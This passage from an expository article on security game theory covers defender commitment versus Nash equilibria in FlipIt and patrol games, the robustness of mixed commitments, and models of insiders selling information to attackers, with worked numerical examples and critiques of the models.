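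A much smaller error can upset the defender's plan. Suppose the defender with a cost of 0.25 believes that an attack costs 0.5 and moves once a day, but an attack really costs 0.4. The attacker can now profit, and does best by moving 1.12 times a day. The defender controls the resource 45 per cent of the time instead of the expected 75, and receives a payoff of 0.20 instead of 0.5. A defender who knew the true cost would have had an equilibrium payoff of 0.375, so most of the loss comes from the mistake rather than the cheaper attack. An error in the other direction does less damage. If an attack really costs 0.6, the defender moves slightly more often than necessary, and an attacker who works this out will give up. A defender who is unsure should therefore assume that attacks are somewhat cheaper than the best estimate.

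## What does the defender gain by committing first?

A defender who commits to a strategy gives up the freedom to adapt, but gains some influence over what the attacker does. In a two-player zero-sum game that influence is worth nothing. An attacker who has seen the defender's odds picks whatever hurts the defender most, so the best commitment is just the cautious strategy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

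$$\max_x \min_y U_D(x,y) = \min_y \max_x U_D(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the mixed strategies of the defender and the attacker, and $U_D$ is the defender's expected payoff. The defender commits first on the left-hand side, and the attacker commits first on the right. The two sides are equal, so it doesn't matter who goes first. This is only true of mixed strategies. As Conitzer points out, a player of rock-paper-scissors who commits to rock will regret it, but one who commits to a one-third chance of each loses nothing.

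Committing first can help the defender in a nonzero-sum game, and Conitzer explains why it doesn't hurt. The defender can always commit to a strategy from a Nash equilibrium. Every attack the attacker sometimes makes in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender, the defender does at least as well as in the equilibrium. A third player, such as an insider, complicates this, as a later section explains. The best commitment is also usually easier to calculate than a Nash equilibrium. For each possible attack, a linear program finds the defender's best mixed strategy among those that would make the attacker choose it, and the defender then chooses the best result.

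### Steering the attacker to the cheaper attack

In the two-road network of Okamoto and colleagues, the sender's expected loss without commitment is 306/105, or 2.91, whatever an attack on the top road costs. When that cost is 100, the attacker is indifferent if the top road carries 103/105 of the traffic. Suppose the sender commits to slightly less, $103/105 - \varepsilon$. The top road is now slightly less attractive than the bottom one, so the attacker always hits the bottom road, which carries only $2/105 + \varepsilon$ of the traffic. The sender expects to lose

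$$3\left(\frac{2}{105} + \varepsilon\right) = \frac{6}{105} + 3\varepsilon$$

which is about 0.06 when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

The saving depends on the attack cost. For any cost $c$ up to 102, the sender's expected loss under commitment is $3(102-c)/105$.

| Cost of attacking the top road | Sender's expected loss without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 50 | 2.91 | 1.49 |
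| 100 | 2.91 | 0.06 |

When attacks cost nothing, the game is zero-sum and committing first has no benefit. Otherwise, it saves $3c/105$, which is what the attacker spends on attacks, on average, in the Nash equilibrium. This is because the harm in this game equals the attacker's payoff plus the attacker's costs. When the attacker is indifferent between the two attacks, the one with the lower cost does less harm, so the sender steers the attacker towards it.

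Commitment also lets the sender benefit from even a small rise in the attack cost, since each extra unit saves it about 0.03.

But the sender needs to know the attack cost quite accurately. If the sender puts just under 103/105 of the traffic on the top road and an attack there really costs 99, the attacker hits it and the sender loses about 100. A sender who puts only 100/105 of the traffic there expects to lose 0.14 instead of 0.06, but is safe as long as the attack costs more than 97.

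### Announcing a rate in FlipIt

In the FlipIt game where players move at regular intervals, the side with the higher move cost gets a payoff of zero in Nash equilibrium. In the version with commitment, the defender announces a rate of $d$ moves a day and sticks to it, but the attacker still can't see when each move happens.

As before, the attacker stays out if $d$ is above $1/(2C_A)$. The defender then controls the resource all the time and pays only for the moves. The cheapest way to do this is to move at just above that rate, which gives a payoff of almost

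$$1 - \frac{C_D}{2C_A}$$

At exactly $1/(2C_A)$ the attacker is indifferent, so the defender gets the full amount only if the attacker breaks the tie by staying out.

The defender can also choose a lower rate and tolerate attacks. The attacker is then the faster side and has a payoff of $1 - d/(2a) - C_A a$, which is highest when $a = \sqrt{d/(2C_A)}$. Putting this into the defender's payoff gives

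$$\frac{d}{2a} - C_D d = \sqrt{\frac{C_A d}{2}} - C_D d$$

The best rate is $d = C_A/(8C_D^2)$. The attacker responds with $a = 1/(4C_D)$, and the defender's payoff is $C_A/(8C_D)$.

Deterrence and tolerance are equally good when $1 - C_D/(2C_A) = C_A/(8C_D)$. In the relevant range, this happens when $C_D = (1 + \sqrt{3}/2)\,C_A \approx 1.87\,C_A$. If defence costs more than that, the defender should tolerate attacks. Van Dijk and colleagues prove a theorem with the same rates and payoffs, and write the threshold in the equivalent form $C_A = (4-\sqrt{12})\,C_D$.

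The table again keeps the attacker's move cost at 0.5.

| Defender's move cost | Defender's payoff: Nash | Defender's payoff: commitment | Attacker's payoff: Nash | Attacker's payoff: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

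In the bottom three rows, the defender moves about once a day with or without commitment, so the whole gain comes from the attacker's response, as in the archive game. With a move cost of 0.75, which is 1.5 times the attacker's, the defender has to move more than twice as often as in the Nash equilibrium, but gets 0.25 instead of nothing. A defender with the higher move cost can therefore keep the attacker out, but only by committing.

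In the top two rows, both sides gain. A defender with a move cost of 1 slows from one move every 4 days to one every 16, and the attacker slows from one every 2 days to one every 4. The defender's share of control halves, but its spending on moves falls by three quarters.

Tullock's contest, where more effort gives a better chance of winning, has a similar pattern. Take a prize worth 10 and a defender whose effort costs 4 per unit against the attacker's 1. The defender should commit to spending 0.63, instead of the 1.6 it would spend if both sides moved at once. This raises the defender's payoff from 0.40 to 0.63 and the attacker's from 6.40 to 7.66. With the costs reversed, the defender should commit to 2.5 units of effort, which is enough to make the attacker give up and raises the defender's payoff from 6.40 to 7.50. With equal costs, commitment gains nothing, whereas in FlipIt it gains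 the most when costs are equal. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) studies this kind of contest on several battlefields with fixed budgets. It gives exact conditions for the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria to coincide, and an example in which the player who moves second also gains.

### What if the attacker isn't watching?

All of these gains require the attacker to know what the defender has committed to. Suppose the defender with a move cost of 0.75 moves just over once a day, but the attacker hasn't noticed and attacks at the Nash rate of two attacks every three days. The defender's payoff is then about −0.08, which is worse than the zero it gets in the Nash equilibrium. But if each attack also reveals when the defender last moved, deterrence requires moving twice as often, and those moves would cost this defender more than deterrence is worth.

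Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games, the defender can play her best commitment without knowing whether the attacker is watching. They prove that any best commitment is also a Nash strategy if the attacker hits only one target and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. This is why the guard's odds were 0.2 in both equilibria of the archive game.

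The proof is by contradiction. Let $E^*$ be the lowest payoff to which the defender can hold the attacker, and suppose that the best commitment left the attacker with more. The defender could instead start from a strategy that holds the attacker to $E^*$ and withdraw a little cover from each target that was tempting under the original commitment, until each was worth slightly more than $E^*$ to the attacker. The attacker would still choose one of those targets, but they would all have more cover than under the original commitment. The defender would be better off, so the original commitment wasn't the best one. The best commitment therefore holds the attacker to $E^*$, and every strategy that does this is a Nash strategy. The condition on schedules lets the defender withdraw cover from one target without changing the cover on the others.

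The Nash equilibria of these games are also interchangeable, as in a zero-sum game, so any equilibrium strategy the defender picks forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy the attacker picks. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's may differ.

Airport checkpoints meet the condition because each one covers a single road, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. Each cell gives the payoffs when the attacked flight has a marshal and when it doesn't.

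| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 or 9 | −2 or −3 | 1 or 0 |
| Attacker | 2 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 |

The attacker never wants to attack flight 3 or 4, so in the Nash equilibrium the marshal always takes the first pair, flights 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers flight 2, and the defender gets −2. The defender would rather have an attack on flight 1, but putting the marshal on the first pair deters attacks on flight 1 more than on flight 2. The defender's best commitment is to send the marshal on the second pair half the time. This makes the attacker indifferent between flights 1 and 2, and the defender gets 9.5 under the usual assumption that ties break in the defender's favor. A marshal could in theory fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking.

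Such cases seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, fewer than 6 per cent of games had a commitment strategy that was not also a Nash strategy, and such games disappeared as the number of available schedules grew.

They were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even if each guard covered a single target. This is because a guard can deter an attack without being much use if the attack happens. Suppose one guard protects a dam and two warehouses from an attacker who will hit two of the three (the payoffs come from the same paper, but the names do not).

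| | Dam | Each warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, with or without the guard | −10 or −11 | 0 or −3 |
| Attacker, with or without the guard | 1 or 3 | 0 or 2 |

If the defender takes the attack as given, the guard saves 1 at the dam and 3 at a warehouse, so in the Nash equilibrium the guard never goes to the dam. The attacker always hits the dam, and the defender's expected payoff is −12.5. Under the best commitment, the guard is at the dam two thirds of the time and at each warehouse one sixth of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker switch to the two warehouses. The defender's expected payoff is then −5.

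Here the defender does have to choose between the Nash and commitment strategies. If the attacker isn't watching and plays the Nash strategy, the commitment strategy gives the defender −12.83, only 0.33 worse than the Nash strategy. If the attacker is watching, the commitment strategy is 7.5 better, so it is the better choice as long as the chance of being watched is at least 5 per cent. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a larger game in which the attacker observes the defender's odds with some known probability. A strategy that is best in both original games is also an equilibrium strategy in the larger game, whatever that probability is. Otherwise, the equilibrium strategy in the larger game may differ from the best strategy in either original game, and they leave designing fast methods to find it to later work.

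Many applied models assume that the attacker sees the defender's full strategy. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* concedes that surveillance probably wouldn't reveal that much, but argues that planning for a stronger attacker may make the system more robust. That reasoning is doubtful in a nonzero-sum game. The owner of the archive expects to lose 0.20 to a thief who has watched the building and 0.91 to one who hasn't, so it is optimistic to assume that the thief is well informed.

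### How long does the attacker have to watch?

Real attackers have to estimate the odds of a patrol from the finite number they observe. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study an attacker who responds to such an estimate. They prove that in most nonzero-sum games where the defender's best commitment is mixed, even slight uncertainty substantially lowers the defender's payoff.

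The archive game shows how bad this can be. Suppose the thief watches for 30 nights and goes for the archive if the guard was there on fewer than six of them. Six nights is 20 per cent, the level of coverage that would make the two targets equally attractive.

| Probability of guarding the archive | Chance that the thief goes for the archive | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 43% | 3.53 |
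| 0.25 | 20% | 1.72 |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0.6% | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.02% | 0.50 |

The theoretically best commitment now gives the owner almost four times the loss of the Nash equilibrium. A commitment of 0.25 is also worse than not committing, even though it leaves some margin for errors about the thief's payoffs. The owner should choose about 0.4 and accept a loss twice the theoretical minimum.

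Under the 0.20 strategy, the thief's estimate falls on the wrong side about half the time, no matter how many nights the thief watches. With any margin above 0.20, the mistakes become rarer the longer the thief watches. Muthukumar and Sahai propose this kind of margin in general and show that it can shrink as the attacker sees more, so that the defender's payoff approaches the ideal one. They also show that a defender can gain only a little by misleading the attacker about the odds, so an owner with a good schedule should probably let the thief see it clearly.

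In a zero-sum game none of this is a worry, because a mistaken attacker can only do a cautious defender a favour.

### Can the defender always break the tie?

The owner of the archive can break the thief's tie by shifting the odds slightly, but Okamoto and colleagues object that a defender may have no room to shift. In their single-road network, the attacker is indifferent between causing 5 units of harm and causing 3. The standard solution puts the sender's loss at 3, but the sender has to use the road and can't stop the attacker from causing 5. Assuming the worst about every tie doesn't work in general either, because the game may then have no equilibrium, as in the archive example. Okamoto and colleagues propose a method that starts from the Nash strategy, works out which attacks a small shift can bring about, and assumes the worst about the rest. It finds the best result near that starting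 point, but there may be a better one elsewhere.

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) extends the objection to ordinary patrols. In one of its examples, a single patrol can visit either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered or not | 1 or −1 | 100 or 0 | 2 or −2 | 30 or −3 |
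| Attacker, covered or not | −1 or 1 | −2 or 2 | −3 or 3 | −8 or 4 |

If the patrol visits the first three targets with probability $c$, they are worth $1-2c$, $2-4c$ and $3-6c$ to the attacker. All three are worth zero when $c$ is one half. The standard solution chooses this point and assumes the attacker picks target 2, which gives the defender a payoff of 50. But the attacker never strictly prefers target 2. The attacker prefers target 3 when $c$ is just below one half and target 1 when it is just above, and the defender gets about 0 in both cases. The best outcome the defender can induce is an attack on target 4, with $c$ just above 9/14, for a payoff of about 8.8.

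In ten sets of random games with several patrols, Guo and colleagues found that the standard solution overestimated the payoff the defender could bring about in 18 to 38 per cent of cases. In 4 to 14 per cent, a different strategy would have guaranteed the defender a higher payoff. Their corrected solution takes about as long to compute. They also prove that the problem does not arise when schedules meet the condition that Korzhyk and colleagues use and the attacked target has some cover. The two groups disagree about whether port patrols meet that condition. Korzhyk and colleagues say they do, while Guo and colleagues treat a patrol boat's route as fixed.

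These failures depend on exact coincidences in the payoffs. If an uncovered target 2 were worth 2.01 to the attacker instead of 2, the attacker would strictly prefer it for a narrow range of $c$, and the defender could get the 50. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that the payoffs a committed player might get form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in games without such coincidences. The random games of Guo and colleagues used whole-number payoffs between −5 and 5, which makes coincidences common, so their percentages probably overstate the problem. But a near-coincidence is hardly better in practice, because with the 2.01 the defender has to keep $c$ between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, and no expert knows an attacker's payoffs well enough to aim for that.

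Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that the tie is to be expected when the best commitment is mixed. They call a commitment unstable if the attacker has another best response that leaves the defender worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the best commitment is unique, and is either a single action and stable or a mixed strategy and unstable. So although the defender can usually get as close as they like to the promised payoff, the exact optimal strategy is fragile whenever it is mixed. The theorem lets every combination of actions have its own payoff, so it doesn't strictly cover larger security games, where payoffs depend only on what happens at the attacked target. It fits the archive game well, where the same odds can lead to a loss of 0.20 or 8, depending on which best response the attacker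 chooses.

Bulinski and colleagues also warn against settling too close to the tie, because an attacker who makes small mistakes can then do great damage. At odds of 0.201, the jewellery is worth 1.608 to the thief and the archive 1.598. A thief who ignores a difference of 0.01 may well take the archive, and if so the owner expects to lose 7.99. At odds of 0.4, the thief would give up 2 out of a possible 3.2 by taking the archive.

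## How do models price inside information?

Depending on the model, an insider may lower the cost of attacks or make them quicker, tell the attacker sooner what the defender has done, or leak part of the resource directly. Some models also make the insider a separate player whose payoff depends on how much they help. These modeling choices determine what the attacker is buying, and so how much the attacker should be willing to pay.

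Feng, Zheng and colleagues, in *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, model an insider who affects how quickly the attacker learns of the defender's moves. An attacker with a stolen password normally finds out that the defender has changed it only when a login fails. An insider can shorten that delay for a fee, or lengthen it if helping the defender pays better. *BG-FlipIn* instead models an insider who leaks part of the resource. If a defender controls the resource 75 per cent of the time and an insider leaks a fifth of it, the defender keeps the equivalent of 60 per cent control.

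Inside knowledge alone may not be worth much. In *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues model a thief who copies files out of a company through an employee's account, while the defender watches for unusually large uploads. They used 12 weeks of records from 5,864 people who uploaded to Google Drive, sorted into seven types. An insider knows the account's type, while an outsider has to work it out by watching. The outsider's expected haul was about 7 to 12 per cent smaller than the insider's, or 16 per cent smaller when all the types were equally common. These figures are rough because the method allowed errors of up to 20 per cent. Control of the account mattered far more. An insider could expect to take 3.56 MB by adding thefts to the account's normal uploads, but 23.71 MB by replacing those uploads.

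### Skipping steps in an attack

In earlier games, such as the one in *Stealthy attacks meets insider threats* (2015), the insider sells the attacker information for a profit, and the information makes attacks cheaper. Liu and Wang object in *FlipIt Game Model-Based Defense Strategy Against Cyberattacks on SCADA Systems* (2021) that such games leave out how the insider helps. SCADA systems monitor and control industrial equipment, such as the substations of a power grid, and an attack on one takes several stages. In Liu and Wang's main example, the attacker has to find a weak point in a database, work out how the vulnerable program operates, and complete two more steps.

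One model represents the attack as a semi-Markov process, which moves between stages at random and spends a random time in each. The probability of each move depends only on the current stage. An attacker who fails at any stage goes back to the start. An insider who describes the structure of the database gives the attacker a chance to skip the first two stages. In simulations, this help cut the average time to take over the system from 84.2 hours to 52.3.

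Liu and Wang then put these times into a version of FlipIt. The defender commits to an average interval between resets, and the attacker notices each reset after a delay and decides whether to attack again. A corrupt insider gets a payment for each reset. In one variant, the insider also bears part of any damage to the system, as an employee who owns shares in the company might.

That insider turned down a payment of 0.1, because helping gave a payoff of −0.0045 and refusing gave −0.0020. At 0.3 the insider accepted, because helping gave −0.0016. At 0.5 the attacker backed out, because hiring the insider gave −0.0004 and attacking alone gave 0.0009. Each payoff changes linearly with the payment, so these figures imply that both sides would agree to any payment between roughly 0.27 and 0.41. Liu and Wang had no real data for their parameters, so the exact range means little. The upper limit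 is also probably too low for a secret deal, because they assume that the defender adjusts the schedule when the attacker hires an insider. The deal would be worth more to the attacker if the defender didn't know about it.

The defender can prevent collusion by making the insider unwilling to sell or the attacker unwilling to buy. When Liu and Wang raised the insider's share of the damage from 0.1 to 0.5, the insider refused a payment of 0.3. When they lowered the cost of resets enough, the defender reset so often that the attacker no longer found the insider worth hiring.

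In a second example, an electricity producer spies on the grid operator to learn when cutting its own output would push up prices. At the right moment, holding back 0.15 MW raises the producer's revenue by about $2,200 an hour and the cost of running the grid by about $2,700. Without an insider, the operator should reset remote access about every 10 hours on average, and the spy can read the data 7 per cent of the time. If an insider gets the spy past the firewall, the best interval falls only to 8.95 hours, but the spy can read the data 31 per cent of the time. The operator would have to reset access every 6.83 hours to drive the spy out.

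Liu and Wang assume that the resets come at random intervals, to keep them unpredictable. But in the game of Laszka and colleagues, where attacks also take time, regular resets are best. That result may not carry over, because the attacker in that game sees each reset immediately. Still, a regular schedule might do better than the ones Liu and Wang calculated.

### A contest of rates

Liu and Wang choose the insider's payment themselves, while Hu, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Defense Strategy against Advanced Persistent Threat with Insiders*, try to derive it from supply and demand. In one layer of their model, an attacker and a defender fight over a computer system, and in the other, several insiders sell information to the attacker.

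Unlike in FlipIt, the attacker can control part of the system. Let $x$ be the attacker's share, $\alpha$ the rate at which the attacker takes over secure resources, and $\beta$ the rate at which the defender recaptures lost ones. Both rates are between 0 and 1. The attacker's share changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha(1-x) - \beta x$$

If the rates stay constant, gains and losses eventually balance, and $x$ settles at $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. At each moment the two sides have the following costs:

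$$\text{attacker: } r_A(1-x)^2 + q_A\alpha^2(1-x)^2 \qquad \text{defender: } r_D x^2 + q_D\beta^2x^2$$

The first term for each player is the cost of not controlling part of the system, and $r$ measures how much the player has at stake. The second term is the cost of effort, which for the attacker means the risk of detection. Effort is squared, so taking over resources twice as fast costs four times as much.

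In the long run the secure share is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the attacker's cost is

$$(r_A + q_A\alpha^2)\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^2$$

The slope of this cost with respect to $\alpha$ has the same sign as $q_A\alpha\beta - r_A$. The attacker should therefore speed up until $\alpha\beta = r_A/q_A$, or until the rate reaches 1. The same reasoning applies to the defender, which gives the best responses

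$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{r_A}{q_A\beta}\right) \qquad \beta = \min\left(1, \frac{r_D}{q_D\alpha}\right)$$

Each side slows down when the other speeds up, because extra effort makes less difference against a fast opponent.

Suppose the ratio of stake to effort cost, $r/q$, is 0.8 for the attacker and 0.4 for the defender. The attacker wants the product of the two rates to be 0.8, and the defender wants it to be 0.4. The product can't equal both, so the attacker speeds up and the defender slows down until the attacker reaches the maximum rate of 1. The defender then chooses a rate of 0.4, and the attacker ends up with $1/1.4$, or about 71 per cent, of the system.

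The side with the higher ratio always ends up at the maximum rate, however small its lead.

| Attacker's ratio | Defender's ratio | Attack rate | Recapture rate | Attacker's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1 | 28% |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 71% |

If both ratios equal 0.4, any two rates whose product is 0.4 form an equilibrium, and the attacker's share can range from 29 to 71 per cent. If both ratios are above 1, both sides act at their maximum rates and each controls half the system.

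The attacker's share depends heavily on the maximum rate. If the maximum were 2 instead of 1, the attacker in the example would choose 2, the defender would choose 0.2, and the attacker's share would rise from 71 to 91 per cent. With no maximum there would be no equilibrium, because the attacker would keep speeding up and the defender would keep slowing down. Hu and colleagues give no reason for a limit of 1, so the 71 per cent depends on an assumption that has little to do with either side's costs.

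When they also let the rates vary over time, the steady-state rates are the same as before, but each side's best rate depends on how much of the system the attacker currently controls. A defender facing a stealthy attacker can't observe this and would have to infer it from both sides' costs. Chen and colleagues use the same equation for $x$ but keep the rates constant because the players can't see $x$ in real time.

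### A market for secrets

In the second layer, the attacker's demand for inside information rises with the attack rate. Let $n$ be the number of insiders and $u_i$ the amount that insider $i$ sells. If the price adjusted immediately, it would be

$$\hat p = A - (u_1 + \dots + u_n)$$

where $A$ is higher when the attacker demands more. Instead, the actual price $p$ moves towards $\hat p$ at a speed set by $s$:

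$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s(\hat p - p)$$

Selling $u_i$ also exposes the insider to a detection risk worth $cu_i + \frac{1}{2}u_i^2$, so each extra piece of information is riskier to sell than the last. The insider's profit at any moment is

$$pu_i - cu_i - \tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2$$

The simplest case has no price delay, so $p = \hat p$. An insider who sells slightly more earns the current price on the extra amount, but lowers the price of everything else they sell and takes on more risk. These effects balance when

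$$A - (u_1 + \dots + u_n) - c - 2u_i = 0$$

The insiders are identical, so they all sell the same amount:

$$u = \frac{A-c}{n+2}$$

Economists call this Cournot competition, in which each seller chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. The next table shows the results for $A = 10$ and $c = 4$.

| Insiders | Each sells | Total sales | Price | Each insider's profit | Attacker pays in total |
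|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 3.38 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 25 |

With four insiders instead of one, the attacker gets twice as much information for one and a half times the money. If the four agreed to sell only 0.67 each, the price would be 7.33 and each would make 2 instead of 1.5. But they would first have to find one another, which is hard because people who sell their employer's secrets tend to hide it from their colleagues. This secrecy also makes it odd that the formula assumes each insider knows how many others are selling.

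The defender can reduce sales by watching employees more closely, which raises $c$. With four insiders, raising $c$ from 4 to 7 cuts total sales from 4 to 2, as much as removing three of the insiders would. The insiders stop selling once $c$ reaches 10.

When the price adjusts slowly, insiders sell more. Let $\rho$ be the rate at which they discount future profits. In the steady state each one sells

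$$u = \frac{(s+\rho)(A-c)}{(n+2)s + (n+1)\rho}$$

An insider who sells more now still gets close to the old price. The price falls later, when an impatient insider cares less about it. If $s$ equals $\rho$, each of the four insiders sells 1.09 instead of 1, and the price is 5.64 instead of 6. If the price adjusts extremely slowly, each would sell 1.2, as if their own sales had no effect on the price. If the price adjusts very quickly, or the insiders are very patient, the result is the same as in the simple case.

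This is an ordinary economic model with insiders in place of firms. *Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices* (Cellini and Lambertini, 2004) derives the same formula for companies that commit to a sales plan at the start. It also shows that companies sell more if they can react to the current price, because each knows that its rivals will cut back if its extra sales push the price down. With $s$ equal to $\rho$, four insiders who behaved this way could each sell as much as 1.15. Insiders can hardly make binding promises about future crimes, so reacting to the current price seems more realistic than the fixed plans that Hu and colleagues assume. It is also better for the attacker, who gets more information at a lower price.

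Findings differ on what happens when prices adjust almost instantly. Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, found that if two sellers react to the price, it stays below the simple Cournot price however fast it adjusts. A later technical note of the same title shows that this gap comes from treating time as continuous and disappears when the sellers act in separate periods. The simple Cournot formula is therefore probably a reasonable guide to markets where prices adjust quickly.

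In their numerical study, Hu and colleagues set both effort costs to 10, the attacker's stake to 2 and the defender's to 8. The attack rate settles at 0.2 and the defence rate at 1, and the attacker controls 16.7 per cent of the system. Swapping the stakes swaps the rates, which would give the attacker 83.3 per cent. For the market, they use the first case with two insiders, $c = 10$, no price delay and $A = 500\alpha^2$. The insiders' sales fall as the attack rate falls, and once the rate reaches 0.2, each insider sells 2.5 at a price of 15.

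They simulate only that market, so they don't test how the number of insiders or the risk of detection affects sales. The demand formula also seems arbitrary. The attacker buys nothing at attack rates below about 0.14, but at a rate of 1 each insider would sell 122.5, 49 times as much as at a rate of 0.2.

### Does the information help the attacker?

The two layers connect only through the attack rate, which determines the demand for information. Hu and colleagues write that inside information can make attacks cheaper, but neither the information nor the payment for it appears in the attacker's cost formula. In the example with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, the attacker controls 71 per cent of the system whether the insiders sell four units or none. An attacker who wanted to minimise total costs would therefore buy nothing, so the model describes how insiders would share the attacker's money but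 doesn't explain why the attacker would spend it. Closer monitoring likewise reduces the insiders' sales without making the system any safer.

Chen and colleagues complain that most earlier models ignore the insider's effect on the intrusion, and they add the missing terms to the attacker's cost. If the insider sells a share $\gamma$ of the information, the cost at each moment becomes

$$\left[p_A(1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma^2 + q_A\alpha^2\right](1-x)^2$$

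where $p_A$, the weight on the risk of detection, is between 0 and 1, and $\gamma^2$ is the payment. The insider's best choice is always to sell everything or nothing. Selling everything replaces $p_A$ with 1, which is larger, so the attacker pays more for the information than it saves. The attacker would be better off refusing, but in this model only the insider decides how much to sell. *BG-FlipIn* has a similar gap, because the attacker pays a corrupt insider for leaked resources that count as a loss to the defender but not as a gain to the attacker.

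A simple way to connect the layers of Hu and colleagues' model is to assume that the information halves the attacker's effort cost. The attacker should then pay at most the resulting saving in total cost. Suppose the defender's ratio is 0.4 and the attacker's stake is 8. If the attacker's effort cost falls from 10 to 5, the rates don't change, because the attacker was already at full speed. The attacker's total cost falls from 1.47 to 1.06, so the information is worth 0.41. But if the effort cost falls from 25 to 12.5, the attacker's ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.64 and overtakes the defender's. The attacker's share of the system rises from 24 to 71 per cent and the total cost falls from 6.06 to 1.67. The information is therefore worth 4.39 to this attacker, who would otherwise be losing, which is more than ten times its value in the first case.

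## When does an insider help the attacker, and when the defender?

An insider who earns money by selling secrets and loses little by it will always side with the attacker. *Stealthy attacks meets insider threats* models this situation in the first three-player version of FlipIt. The defender chooses how often to move, and the attacker and the insider respond. The paper solves the game for two ways of trading the information. In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues note that the insider in the earlier game always hurts the defender.

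Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games*, restate the game in a form that makes the reason easy to see. The defender fixes a rate of $d$ moves a day, the insider then sells an amount of information $y$, and the attacker finally chooses a rate of $a$ attacks a day. If the attacker is the faster side, the payoffs are

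$$\text{defender: } \frac{d}{2a} - C_D d \qquad \text{insider: } \rho\frac{d}{2a} + y$$

$$\text{attacker: } 1 - \frac{d}{2a} - C_A(1-y)^2a - y$$

where $\rho$, which is less than 1, is the insider's stake in the organisation and also the most information the insider can sell. The information cuts the attacker's move cost by a factor of $(1-y)^2$, so the attacker speeds up and the defender's share of control falls by a fraction $y$. That share is at most one half to begin with. The insider's stake therefore loses at most $\rho y/2$ while the sale brings in $y$, and the insider always sells the maximum.

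The next table uses an attack cost of 0.5, a defence cost of 1 and a maximum sale of 0.2.

| | No insider | Insider sells 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the defender's moves | 16 | 25 |
| Defender in control | 12.5% | 8% |
| Defender's payoff | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attacker's payoff | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The attacker is also worse off. At any defence rate that leaves attacks profitable, buying the information multiplies the attacker's payoff by $1-y$, so the attacker would refuse the deal if the game allowed it. Only the insider gains, and in this game the insider runs no risk of being caught. Chen and colleagues added their risk term to account for that risk.

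### An insider with something to lose

In Feng and colleagues' follow-up, the insider can shorten or lengthen the attacker's delay in noticing a defensive move. The delay is random, and when it ends the attacker can attack right away and succeed immediately. If the defender moves again before the attacker notices, the attacker misses that chance. To lengthen the delay, the insider puts extra effort into protecting the target. The insider may well know the target, because the attacker has to reveal part of the plan when approaching the insider.

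The defender uses exponential timing because this attacker could work out a regular timetable even after missing some moves. Suppose the attacker learns of moves on days 0, 12 and 30. The gaps are 12 and 18 days, so a regular timetable would have to repeat every 6 days or some fraction of that. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response to exponential timing is either to attack after noticing each move or never to attack.

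Let $w$ be the rate at which the attacker notices moves, so that $w = 0.1$ means an average delay of 10 days. The insider chooses a level of help $h$ between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, which changes the rate to $w' = (1+h)w$. Positive values help the attacker and negative ones help the defender. If the attacker attacks, the payoffs in the paper are

$$\text{defender: } 1 - \frac{w'-d}{w'+d} - C_D d$$

$$\text{attacker: } \frac{w'-d}{w'+d} - C_A\frac{w'd}{w'+d} - B\max(h,0)$$

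$$\text{insider: } \rho \times (\text{defender's payoff}) - C_I|h| + B\max(h,0)$$

Here $B$ is the fee per unit of help, and $C_I$ covers the insider's effort and the risk of detection. If nobody attacks, the defender gets $1 - C_D d$.

The formula for the attacker's share of control, $(w'-d)/(w'+d)$, is wrong. If the defender moves every 10 days on average and the attacker takes 10 days on average to notice, the formula gives the attacker no control, when the attacker actually has control half the time. Feng and colleagues subtract the average delay from the average gap between the defender's moves, but the attacker only gets in during gaps that outlast the delay, and those are longer than average. The paper's results are still worth working through because they show how a stake in the organisation can change an insider's mind, but several of them no longer hold once the formula is corrected.

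### Working backwards

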